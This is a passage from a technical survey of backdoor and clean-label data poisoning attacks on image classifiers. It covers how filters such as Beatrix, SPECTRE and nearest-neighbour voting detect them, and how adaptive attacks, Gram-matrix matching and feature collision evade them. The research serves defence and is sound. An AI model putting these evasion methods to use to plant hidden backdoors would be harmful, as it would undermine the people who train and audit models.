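| Clean A | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 4 |
| Clean B | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 4 |
| Poisoned A | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| Poisoned B | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0 |

Every activation has a mean of 1 in both the clean and the poisoned group, so the group means are identical. But the two features appear in the same place in the clean images and in different places in the poisoned ones, so multiplying the channels position by position and summing the products separates the groups perfectly.

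A Gram matrix contains these sums for every pair of channels. If $v_{ik}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$, its entries are

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k v_{ik}\,v_{jk}$$

For a vector $x$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, the average of $xx^\top$ is $\mu\mu^\top + S$. Gram matrices therefore capture differences in covariance as well as in the mean.

Beatrix also uses higher-order versions, which give more weight to strong activations:

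$$G^{p}_{ij} = \Big(\sum_k v_{ik}^{\,p}\,v_{jk}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

For example, a channel with activations 1, 1, 1, 1 and another with 2, 0, 0, 0 both have a sum of squares of 4. At order 2, the corresponding entries are 2 and 4, so the matrix distinguishes a weak response everywhere from a strong response in one place. Ma, Wang and colleagues found little benefit beyond order 4.

### Measuring deviation with medians

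A Gram matrix is symmetric, so Beatrix keeps only the entries on and above the diagonal. With 512 channels and four orders, this still leaves about 525,000 numbers per image. The defender may have only 30 clean images per class, far too few to estimate how these numbers vary together, so Beatrix checks each number separately.

For each entry, it takes the median and the MAD over the clean images of the class and treats anything within ten MADs of the median as normal. The deviation of an entry with value $s$ is

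$$\delta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min \le s \le \max\\[2pt] (\min - s)/\min & \text{if } s < \min\\[2pt] (s-\max)/\max & \text{if } s > \max\end{cases}$$

where min and max are the limits of the normal range. If the median is 4 and the MAD is 0.1, the range runs from 3 to 5. A value of 0 then has a deviation of 1, and a value of 6 has a deviation of 0.2. The outlier score of an image is the average deviation over all its entries.

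To set a threshold, the defender repeatedly holds out some of the clean images, calculates the normal ranges from the rest, and scores the held-out images. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores should flag about 5% of clean images.

These false alarms make a class-level test necessary. Beatrix compares the flagged and unflagged examples of each class using a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two distributions without assuming that they are Gaussian. It starts from a similarity between two examples, $K(x,y) = \exp(-\beta\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, and compares the similarity within the groups with the similarity between them:

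$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,K(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,K(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,K(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from one group and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. If both groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Beatrix subtracts two correction terms that help with small or unequal groups. It then compares the classes using the same median rule and $e^2$ cutoff as SCAn.

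### Triggers that change from image to image

Ma, Wang and colleagues designed Beatrix mainly for attacks that use a different trigger for each image. In one of these, the input-aware attack, a second network generates the triggers. Some training images carry a trigger made for another image and keep their correct labels. These are also cover examples, and they train the classifier to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for.

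The attacker trains the trigger generator and the classifier together, so the main tests of Beatrix involve an attacker with more control than someone who only supplies data. The table shows how well three filters identified the poisoned classes, measured by the F1 score:

| Trigger | Dataset | Activation clustering | SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all images | Traffic signs | 92.5% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
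| Same for all images | CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Input-aware | Traffic signs | 11.1% | 36.9% | 91.1% |
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 42.1% | 47.1% | 90.9% |
| Invisible, one per image | ImageNet | 50.7% | 51.6% | 91.9% |

For the input-aware attack on traffic signs, the researchers trained 43 networks, one for each possible target class. Beatrix found 41 of the 43 poisoned classes and wrongly flagged 6 of the 1,806 clean ones. SCAn found 19 poisoned classes and wrongly flagged 41 clean ones. The CIFAR-10 results are less certain because they come from only ten networks.

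Part of the improvement comes from dropping the Gaussian assumption. A statistical test rejected a normal distribution for about 60% of the features examined. That result alone doesn't show whether departures from normality matter for detection, but replacing the class-level test in Beatrix with one that assumes Gaussian distributions lowered its F1 score from 91.1% to 75.0% on traffic signs and from 90.9% to 15.4% on CIFAR-10.

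Beatrix was also accurate on individual images. In a CIFAR-10 test set with equal numbers of clean and triggered images, it found 99.0% of the triggered ones, and 95.4% of the images it flagged were triggered. It therefore flagged about 4.8% of the clean images.

In a training set of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned ones, the same rates would remove 495 poisoned images and about 2,360 clean ones. If the class-level test correctly limited removal to the target class, the number of clean images removed would fall to about 240.

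Beatrix could still identify the poisoned class with only eight clean images per class, or with 30 images per class when up to five of those were poisoned. It did less well on some other attacks. It missed the backdoors of Ma, Qiu and colleagues in 82% of tests on traffic signs and in all tests on handwritten digits, even with 30 clean images per class. Yang and colleagues found that Beatrix removed less than half of the poison from TaCT on each of their three datasets.

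An attacker who controls training can also target the Gram matrices directly. Ma, Wang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the Gram matrices of poisoned images toward those of clean images in the target class. At the strongest setting that still produced a working network on CIFAR-10, Beatrix found only 14.0% of the poisoned images at a 1% false alarm rate. The network's accuracy on clean images also fell to 69.5%, a drop the researchers stress.

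A weaker setting gave the attacker a better trade-off. Beatrix found only 51.7% of the poisoned images, while the backdoor worked 94.6% of the time and the network was 89.8% accurate, compared with 93.9% under the ordinary attack. On traffic signs, the same setting was much less effective, and Beatrix still found 93.6% of the poisoned images.

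## Poisons built to blend in with clean examples

The attacker who got past Beatrix by matching Gram matrices had to control the training. Researchers had already used such control against earlier filters. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained a backdoored network alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell from a representation whether the input carried the trigger. The backdoored network minimizes

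$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is its own classification error, $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the discriminator's error and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training therefore pushes the representations of clean and triggered inputs together until the discriminator can only guess.

The researchers stamped a white square on 5% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset. With ordinary training, filtering by spectral signatures left at most 2.4% of the poison in the data. Training against the discriminator raised that to between 47% and 69%, and the attack still succeeded about 90% to 97% of the time after retraining. On CIFAR-10 the filter deleted about 46% of the target class, so deleting the same number of those images at random would have left about 54% of the poison. Activation clustering also failed, even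 though the researchers always deleted the cluster with the higher share of poison.

The poisoned images were the same in both tests, and the filter missed them only when it used representations from the attacker's network. These numbers are therefore weaker evidence about data filters than they seem. A defender who receives data and trains a new network on it is in the same position as in the first test, where the filter removed nearly all of the poisoned images. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a similar result for a related attack, whose success rate fell from 80.8% to 1.9% under the study's defense. The study attributes this drop to the fact that such stealth is hard to transfer to training that doesn't use the attacker's objective.

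Many later attacks also require control of training. For example, Doan, Lao and Li's *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) gives the attacker full access to the model and distinguishes this from attacks that only supply poisoned data. Such attacks matter more to someone checking a finished network. For that task, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) raised the detection rate for Tan and Shokri's attack from 0% to 40% in a test on ten networks.

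### Coordinated poison and simpler filters

There was also early evidence, from much simpler models, that an attacker can defeat filters with data alone. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked linear classifiers, trying to raise the error on ordinary test inputs rather than plant a backdoor. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class.

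"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" tested five filters. One measured a point's distance from the mean of its class, and another measured that distance only along the line between the two class means. The other three used the point's training loss, its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbor, and how much of the point lies outside the main directions of variation in the data.

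Placing the poisoned points close together defeats the nearest-neighbor filter, because each one then has near neighbors. It also helps against the loss filter, since fitting a group reduces training loss more than fitting one isolated point. The filters based on class means are harder to evade this way, because 3% poison cannot move a mean very far. For these filters, the attacker works out which region the filter accepts and searches it for the most damaging points.

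Koh and colleagues also proved that bunching the poisoned points together need not weaken the attack. For two common kinds of binary linear classifier, two distinct poisoned points, one per class, can reproduce the effect of any larger set if the region of accepted points in each class is fixed and convex.

The attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters the defender used. An attack on a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s had almost no effect. The attacker also had unusual advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure.

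A poisoned point doesn't have to look anomalous by itself, but filters that use a deep network's representations may still detect it. A tight group of poisoned points can pull one of the main directions of variation toward itself, which hides the group from a filter that only measures deviation outside those directions. The spectral signatures method scores points along the top direction, where the same group would stand out.

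### Why true labels and weaker triggers reduce separation

Qi and colleagues tested latent separability directly, with an attacker who supplies only a small part of the data and cannot change the training objective, but can choose examples that have a similar effect. They built two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, from the blended and patch triggers of earlier work. In both, the attacker adds triggers to images from all classes, mislabels some of them as the target class, and keeps the true labels on the rest, which serve as cover examples.

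The cover examples address both of the usual explanations for separation. One is that the network responds so strongly to the trigger that it drowns out everything else. Imagine a network that can see only whether the trigger is present. If a share $q$ of the triggered images carry the target label, and the network predicts that label with probability $p$, its average loss on them is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

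which is smallest at $p=q$. Without cover examples, $q$ is 1 in a dirty-label attack, so a stronger response to the trigger always lowers the loss. If half of the triggered images keep their true labels, the best value of $p$ is about one half, and an overwhelming response makes the loss worse.

The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule ("sticker means speed limit"). That rule no longer fits the data, because the attacker mislabels only some of the triggered images, chosen at random. To fit the labels, the network has to combine the trigger with other details of each image, so its representations should mix the trigger with ordinary features. The cover examples in TaCT, the source-specific attack, still allow a simple rule ("a stop sign with a sticker means speed limit"), which may be why they hide the poison less well.

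Cover examples also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker uses weaker triggers in the training data than at test time. The full trigger can then produce a stronger response than the one the cover examples taught the network to suppress. Weaker triggers should also bring the poisoned representations closer to the clean ones. By the covariance formula behind spectral signatures, if the distance between the poisoned mean and the clean mean is halved, the added variance falls to a quarter.

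The training triggers also vary from image to image, so the poisoned representations scatter instead of all shifting in one direction. Much the same happened when Hayase and colleagues split the poison over several pixels.

### Six ordinary attacks and two adaptive ones

In the main experiment, each attack mislabeled or altered 150 CIFAR-10 images, which is 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. Qi and colleagues averaged three runs. They trained networks with and without random flips and crops and reported the better result for the defender. The table shows the share of the 150 poisoned images that each filter removed:

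| Attack | Silhouette score | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blended | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Input-aware | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Invisible, one per image | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
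| Adaptive-Blend | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack success rates before filtering and after retraining were:

| Attack | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Blended | 89.0% | 58.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 5.7% |
| Input-aware | 97.5% | 72.4% | 69.7% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
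| Invisible, one per image | 95.3% | 1.1% | 95.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 40.8% | 62.2% | 32.9% | 1.6% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 96.4% | 65.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 62.0% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 93.1% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE stopped all six ordinary attacks but neither of the adaptive ones. In these tests it deletes 225 images from one class. Deleting that many at random from the target class would remove about 4% of the poison. SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the poison on Adaptive-Blend, which is barely better. It removed none on Adaptive-Patch, which suggests that it chose the wrong class.

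A defense can miss poison even when it is separable from clean examples. Activation clustering and SCAn found none of the ordinary blended poison, which SPECTRE removed almost completely. On the clean-label attack, averages of 33.3% and 66.7% over three runs probably mean that a filter found all the poison in some runs and none in the others, where its test for a poisoned class failed.

The silhouette scores are more direct evidence. The researchers computed them from the true division into clean and poisoned images, so they measure separation whether or not a filter finds it. Every ordinary attack scored above 0.26, and the adaptive ones scored about 0.1. The thresholds for activation clustering don't apply to these scores, because k-means chooses its own division.

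The adaptive attacks used more triggered images in total because they added 150 or 300 cover examples. When the researchers gave five of the ordinary attacks 300 poisoned images each, SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poison. It still removed 84% when the blended attack used only 50 poisoned images, and it removed 94.7% when the researchers used Adaptive-Patch's triggers without cover examples.

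### What stealth costs the attacker

Adding cover examples makes the backdoor less reliable. Qi and colleagues kept the 150 mislabeled images of Adaptive-Blend and varied the number of cover examples:

| Cover examples | Attack success before filtering | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
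| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Using no cover examples works best for the attacker when there is no filter, but worst against SPECTRE. About 200 cover examples are enough to avoid detection, and adding more only weakens the attack.

The first row shows that weaker, varied triggers help the attacker a little by themselves, since SPECTRE removed 96.4% of the ordinary blended poison. Cover examples with an ordinary trigger did worse for the attacker overall. SPECTRE removed 28.0% of that poison, but the attack succeeded only 52.1% of the time before filtering and 32.5% afterwards. Combining the two methods therefore works much better than using either alone.

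The number of mislabeled images also affects how often an attack succeeds and how easily it is detected. With 50 of them, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 18.1% of the time, while the ordinary blended attack succeeded 69.7% of the time. As the number approached 1,000, both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect. Qi and colleagues explain that a trigger repeated so often stands out statistically, and that the network learns a strong response to it despite the cover examples.

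Adaptive-Patch has a better trade-off, with a success rate of 75.1% from 50 mislabeled images and 97.5% from 150. The researchers concede that its patches may be easier for a person to see. Not every attack faces this trade-off. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for data that pairs images with text, reports one attack that could be adapted to reduce detection without becoming less effective.

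The results were more mixed on other networks and datasets. On VGG-16, an older architecture, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 53.3% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, while the other three filters found none of either. On traffic signs, spectral signatures removed 43.0% and 74.4% of the two poisons, respectively, but also discarded 18% to 25% of the clean images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, activation clustering and SCAn missed the ordinary attacks as well, so their failure on the adaptive ones is weak evidence that the adaptive design works. SPECTRE gives a clearer comparison because it removed all of the ordinary poison and none of the adaptive poison.

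### The difference that remains

Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples marked as clean or poisoned to find the boundary that best separated their representations. The two groups lay much closer together under the adaptive attacks than under ordinary ones, but their distributions still visibly differed. The researchers plotted the same examples they had used to fit the boundary, which may exaggerate the difference.

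A defender doesn't have those labels and has to guess which of many directions matters, and ordinary variation among the clean images can hide a small shift. Extra information might make the remaining difference usable. Yang and colleagues' filter, which uses a small reference set, detects more than 99.5% of the poison on average across twelve attacks, including Adaptive-Blend. Confusion Training doesn't need clusters because it looks for examples that a network can still fit after training on deliberately mislabeled clean data.

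Poison that blends in at one layer can also leave traces in the network's weights. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried nine methods of repairing a backdoored network by removing some of its neurons or training it further. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with Adaptive-Blend, which succeeded 99.7% of the time before any repair. Four of the methods lowered this to between 1.2% and 22.4%, but three left it above 95%. One of the four also cut the network's accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%. The experiment used about 2,500 poisoned images, far more than the number at which the attack loses its stealth, so the methods might work differently against a smaller attack.

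### What two counterexamples establish

Latent separability is the claim that poisoned and clean examples form two groups in every backdoor attack, so one working attack without clear clusters refutes it. The adaptive attacks do this, but they do not show that separation is rare. Qi and colleagues found it in all six ordinary attacks and in plots of three more, which used reflections, warped images and wave patterns as triggers. A filter that relies on separation can catch an attacker who does not try to prevent it, but a dataset that passes may still be poisoned.

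*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that poisoned code without explicit triggers left no distinct pattern for activation clustering to find. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) attacked malware detectors with valid program files that stay close to normal files in the detectors' feature spaces. With one source of labels, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average without a defense, and about as often under most combinations of detector and defense.

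*3S-Attack* (2025) hides its trigger from people and from tests of image frequencies. It also tries to make the trigger hard to detect in the network's representations, without access to the training process, but activation clustering still detected some of the poisoned examples.

It is still an open question whether an attacker who supplies only data can make poisoned examples completely indistinguishable from clean ones. Qi and colleagues raised the question and noted that attackers who control training had already done this. The formal constructions of undetectable backdoors also give the attacker control over more than data. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), for example, the attacker supplies the training algorithm. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), no earlier poisoning attack has been proven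 to evade every efficient test.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) defines poisoning mathematically and proves that any effective attack is detectable, because it must change the dataset's statistics. But a detectable change in a whole dataset doesn't imply that the poisoned examples form a cluster in one network's representations, or that a filter can pick them out.

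Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can sometimes reconstruct the rule that activates a backdoor by repeating the attacker's training. The rule must reach the network only through the labels of the training examples, and the defender needs as many correctly labeled examples of the rule as the attacker used. A data filter has no such examples, and Kaneko states that the result does not cover detection. The proof also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch don't meet that condition because they use weaker triggers in training than at test time.

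## Correctly labelled poisons and the nearest-neighbour test

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch rely on wrong labels, so a person who looked closely at a poisoned image could still spot it. Clean-label poisoning removes that clue by keeping the labels correct. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels.

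A correctly labeled image can mislead a network because small changes to its pixels can move its representation a long way. Where the attacker moves the representation determines which filters can find the image.

### Colliding with a chosen image

Feature collision, an attack by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, uses no trigger. The attacker picks one test image and wants the network to misclassify it exactly as it is. Suppose this image $t$ is a photograph of a stop sign, and the target class is "speed limit". The attacker takes an ordinary picture $b$ of a speed-limit sign and turns it into the poisoned image

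$$p = \arg\min_x\ \lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

where $f$ computes the representation. The first term moves the representation of the poisoned image toward that of the stop sign. The second keeps its pixels close to the original picture, so a person still sees a speed-limit sign and labels it correctly. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

During training, the network has to learn to classify a point among stop signs as "speed limit". The chosen photograph lies at almost the same point, so the network tends to classify it the same way.

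The attack works best in transfer learning, where the owner takes someone else's trained network and retrains only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues did this with 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. They repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test images, and it succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit all the images, including the poisoned one.

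A single poisoned image failed when the researchers retrained every layer. The network adjusted its early layers until the activations for a poisoned frog were again close to those for other frogs, while those for the chosen airplane stayed close to those for other airplanes. The researchers then used 50 poisoned images, blending a faint copy of the chosen image into each, and got a network to classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

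This is a problem for filters that rely on a network trained on the suspect data, because that training can move the poisoned images back among clean images with the same label, where they no longer stand out.

### Surrounding the chosen image

Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the network, because an image that collides with the stop sign in one network may miss it in another. The convex polytope attack by Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, relaxes this requirement by placing several poisoned images around the chosen one. The attacker tries to make the chosen representation a weighted average of the poisoned ones:

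$$f(t) = \sum_j c_j f(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

Suppose the last layer outputs "speed limit" whenever the score $w\cdot f(x)+a$ is positive. The chosen image's score is the same weighted average of the poisoned images' scores, so if those are all positive, its score is positive too and the network misclassifies it.

The poisoned images don't have to be close to the chosen image. If the poisoned images are at (0, 2) and (4, 2), a chosen image at (2, 2) is two units from each. Any straight boundary that puts both poisoned images on the "speed limit" side also puts the chosen image there, because it lies between them. Zhu and colleagues reached success rates above 50% on networks the attacker had not seen, with poisoned images making up 1% of the training set.

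In this attack, the chosen image often ends up near the edge of the surrounding group, where a small difference between networks can leave it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) gives all the poisoned images equal weight, which puts the chosen image near the center.

### Backdoors with correct labels

In the label-consistent backdoors of Turner and colleagues, the attacker makes images harder to recognize and then stamps a trigger on them. To make an image harder to recognize, the attacker either uses an image generator to blend it toward another class or adds a small distortion that raises another network's error. With the second method, 75 poisoned images, or 1.5% of the target class, were enough for the attack to succeed more than 50% of the time for half of the classes.

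Turner and colleagues tracked the network's error on these images during training. With the trigger, the error was similar to that on clean images or lower, but it stayed high throughout training when the trigger was removed. The network therefore recognized the poisoned images mainly by their trigger and the clean ones by their ordinary features, a difference that a filter can look for.

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both caught nearly all the label-consistent poison in the tests by Qi and colleagues. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) is therefore too broad when it states that clean-label poison defeats plain spectral filters because it lies on or near the legitimate data.

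Such attacks are also becoming easier to prepare. *Checkerboard* (2026) calculates its trigger from a formula, without training a network or using any data, and reports better results than earlier clean-label attacks that limit how much each pixel can change.

Hidden-trigger backdoors keep the trigger out of the training data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020), the attacker pastes a patch onto images of the source class but never releases them. The attacker then alters images of the target class so that their representations move toward those of the patched images, changing no pixel value by more than 16 out of 255. This is feature collision aimed at a whole group of images. The attacker keeps varying the source images and the position of the patch so that the trigger also works on new images.

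The researchers tested this on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones in the target class and retraining only the last layer. The patch covered less than 2% of an image. Accuracy on source images with the patch fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98.2%. Openly pasting the patch onto mislabelled images worked about equally well.

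### Spectral signatures on hidden triggers

Saha and colleagues then specified the target class for the spectral signatures filter and ran it on that class. The filter flagged 135 of the 900 images. These included none of the 100 poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 of them in the other two.

Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, and the chance of catching none would have been less than one in ten million. The poisoned images must therefore have been close to the class average along the top direction, because the filter gives such images its lowest scores.

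The researchers attribute this to a lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images, but the groups could also have differed in a direction the filter did not use. If poison makes up a ninth of a class, the covariance formula gives an added variance of about a tenth of the squared distance between the groups, in the direction that separates them. If clean images barely vary in that direction, the poison determines the top direction only when the distance exceeds 3.2 standard deviations of the clean images, measured along the direction in which they vary most.

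Training didn't increase the distance either. Tran and colleagues expect a network to amplify a trigger as it learns, but here every layer except the last was frozen, so the representations didn't change.

The filter also compares images only with others that have the same label. A speed-limit sign whose representation lies among those of stop signs may not be extreme for its own class, even though its neighbours have a different label.

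### Letting the neighbors vote

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a filter. For each training example, the filter finds the $k$ examples with the closest representations, whatever their labels. If the example's label is not the most common among these neighbors, the filter removes the example.

The choice of $k$ matters because poisoned images that collide with the same stop sign are close to one another and vote for one another. In a group of $n$ poisoned images, each has at most $n-1$ poisoned neighbors. If $k$ is greater than $2n$, clean images make up more than half of the neighbors, and they win the vote if most of them are stop signs.

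Suppose five poisoned images labeled "speed limit" form a tight group among clean stop signs:

| Clean stop signs | k | Labels of a poisoned image's neighbors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 3 speed limit | Keep |
| 50 | 7 | 4 speed limit, 3 stop | Keep |
| 50 | 10 | 4 speed limit, 6 stop | Remove |
| 50 | 50 | 4 speed limit, 46 stop | Remove |
| 3 | 10 | 4 speed limit, 3 stop, 3 yield | Keep |

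In the last row, poisoned images outnumber the clean stop signs. Each clean stop sign has five poisoned neighbors and only two that are clean stop signs, so the filter removes the clean stop signs and keeps the poison. Aghakhani and colleagues found that poison usually passed the test when it outnumbered the clean examples in the chosen image's true class.

Peri and colleagues recommend copying the examples in small classes until all classes are the same size, so that a class with three examples has as many votes as one with fifty. Without copying, the defense became less reliable when the chosen image's class was less than about 70% as large as the others. With copying, it worked almost every time.

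The defender doesn't know $n$, so the researchers suggest setting $k$ to between one and two times the size of the largest class. This exceeds $2n$ as long as the number of poisoned images is less than half the number of examples in that class. If $k is much larger, a clean example runs out of neighbors from its own class, and neighbors from another class can outvote them. In their tests, accuracy fell slightly once $k$ passed twice the class size and sharply after four times.

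### Results on collisions and polytopes

Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with 16 sets of 50 feature-collision images and 102 sets of five convex-polytope images. They compared it with a filter that removes the examples farthest from the mean of their class:

| Attack | Filter | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Nearest neighbors, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% |
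| Feature collision | Distance from class mean | 395 of 800 | 1.0% |
| Convex polytope | Nearest neighbors, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Convex polytope | Distance from class mean | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

No attack succeeded after the nearest-neighbor filter. The filter removed a small percentage of the clean images, but these outnumbered the poisoned ones. In the polytope tests, it examined 500 images at a time and removed about 21 clean ones along with the five poisoned ones. In the collision tests, it removed about 300 clean images, or 0.6% of the full training set, for every 50 poisoned ones.

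The results of both experiments depend on representations from a network that the researchers had already trained on clean data. Many defenders have no such network. A defender who has only the suspect data would have to train on it first, and the poisoned images might then move back among their own class, as the poisoned frog did.

Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the test with their stronger attack, also on 500 images and with a network pre-trained on clean data. With five poisoned images, setting $k = 10$ reduced the attack success rate from 42.5% to zero. With ten, $k = 10$ removed only 6.5 of them on average, and the attack still succeeded 26.5% of the time. Raising $k$ to 22, just over twice the number of poisoned images, removed an average of 9.9 and reduced the success rate to 0.25%. The rule for choosing $k$ held, although about two thirds of the removed images were clean.

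The filter worked less well when the chosen image didn't belong to any class in the training set. The researchers chose pictures of flowers and tried to make the network classify them as ships. With $k = 50$, the attack succeeded 66% of the time, because the poisoned images had no large group of identically labeled neighbors to outvote them. The filter stopped the attack only when $k$ exceeded 150, and it then removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

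### Low detection rates in a 2026 test

Han and colleagues ran the nearest-neighbor filter on the whole CIFAR-10 training set with 500 poisoned images and $k$ equal to the class size. Besides feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, they tested gradient matching, in which the poisoned images change the network's weights in the same direction as training on the mislabeled chosen image would. They averaged the results over 20 trials:

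| Attack | Largest pixel change | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 34 | 187 | 15% | 0% |
| Feature collision | 22 | 115 | 188 | 35% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 65 | 187 | 100% | 20% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 16 | 176 | 188 | 100% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 22 | 219 | 187 | 95% | 10% |
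| Gradient matching | 8 | 19 | 186 | 75% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 22 | 56 | 186 | 100% | 5% |

The detection rate never exceeded 44%, compared with more than 99% in the original tests. Peri and colleagues counted only poison sets that caused a misclassification, whereas feature collision mostly failed here, so many of its images probably never got close to the chosen image. Bullseye Polytope constrains only the average of the poisoned representations, so with 500 images, many can lie far from the chosen one. Gradient matching doesn't rely on collisions.

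For all three attacks, the filter found more poison when the attacker could change the pixels more. This fits the idea that the filter detects only images that have moved into another class's neighbourhood. The number of clean images removed barely changed, which suggests the filter kept flagging the same unusual images.

The attack success rates still fell substantially. The filter may have removed the poisoned images that mattered most, since those closest to the chosen image are the most likely to have neighbors with a different label. But each row has only 20 trials, so a difference of 10 percentage points is two trials.

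Filters that use other information did better in some of these tests. Gradient-based filtering had mixed results, but the filters of Han and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, which use verified examples, found most of the clean-label poison in their own tests on CIFAR-10.

### Backdoors that stay in their own neighborhood

The nearest-neighbour filter relies on a mismatch between an image's label and the labels of its neighbours in feature space. Feature-collision attacks create this mismatch by design. Hidden-trigger attacks should create it too, because they move poisoned images toward images of the source class in that space, but Saha and colleagues didn't test this.

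Other clean-label backdoors may not create a mismatch. If an attacker adds a faint trigger to ordinary speed-limit signs, a network trained on clean data will probably still place them among speed-limit signs. A network trained on the poisoned data may place them in a separate group, where their nearest neighbors will be other poisoned images with the same label. In both cases, the vote matches the label. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may work less well without the clustering that collision and polytope attacks produce.

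For such backdoors, a defender could return to filters that look for a separate group within each class. Han and colleagues tested two of them on four clean-label backdoors that poisoned 10% of the target class. Narcissus optimizes its trigger to push images strongly toward the target class. The three versions of Wicked Oddities use fixed triggers but select which images of the target class to poison. The table shows attack success rates:

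| Backdoor | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Wicked Oddities, wave | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

Both filters largely stopped Narcissus, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.2% to about 90%. Activation clustering had almost no effect against the selected images, and SPECTRE helped only partly. FLARE, a 2025 filter that combines activations from every hidden layer, reduced all four success rates to about 10% or less, but it left the network only 46% to 55% accurate, which is too low to be useful in practice.

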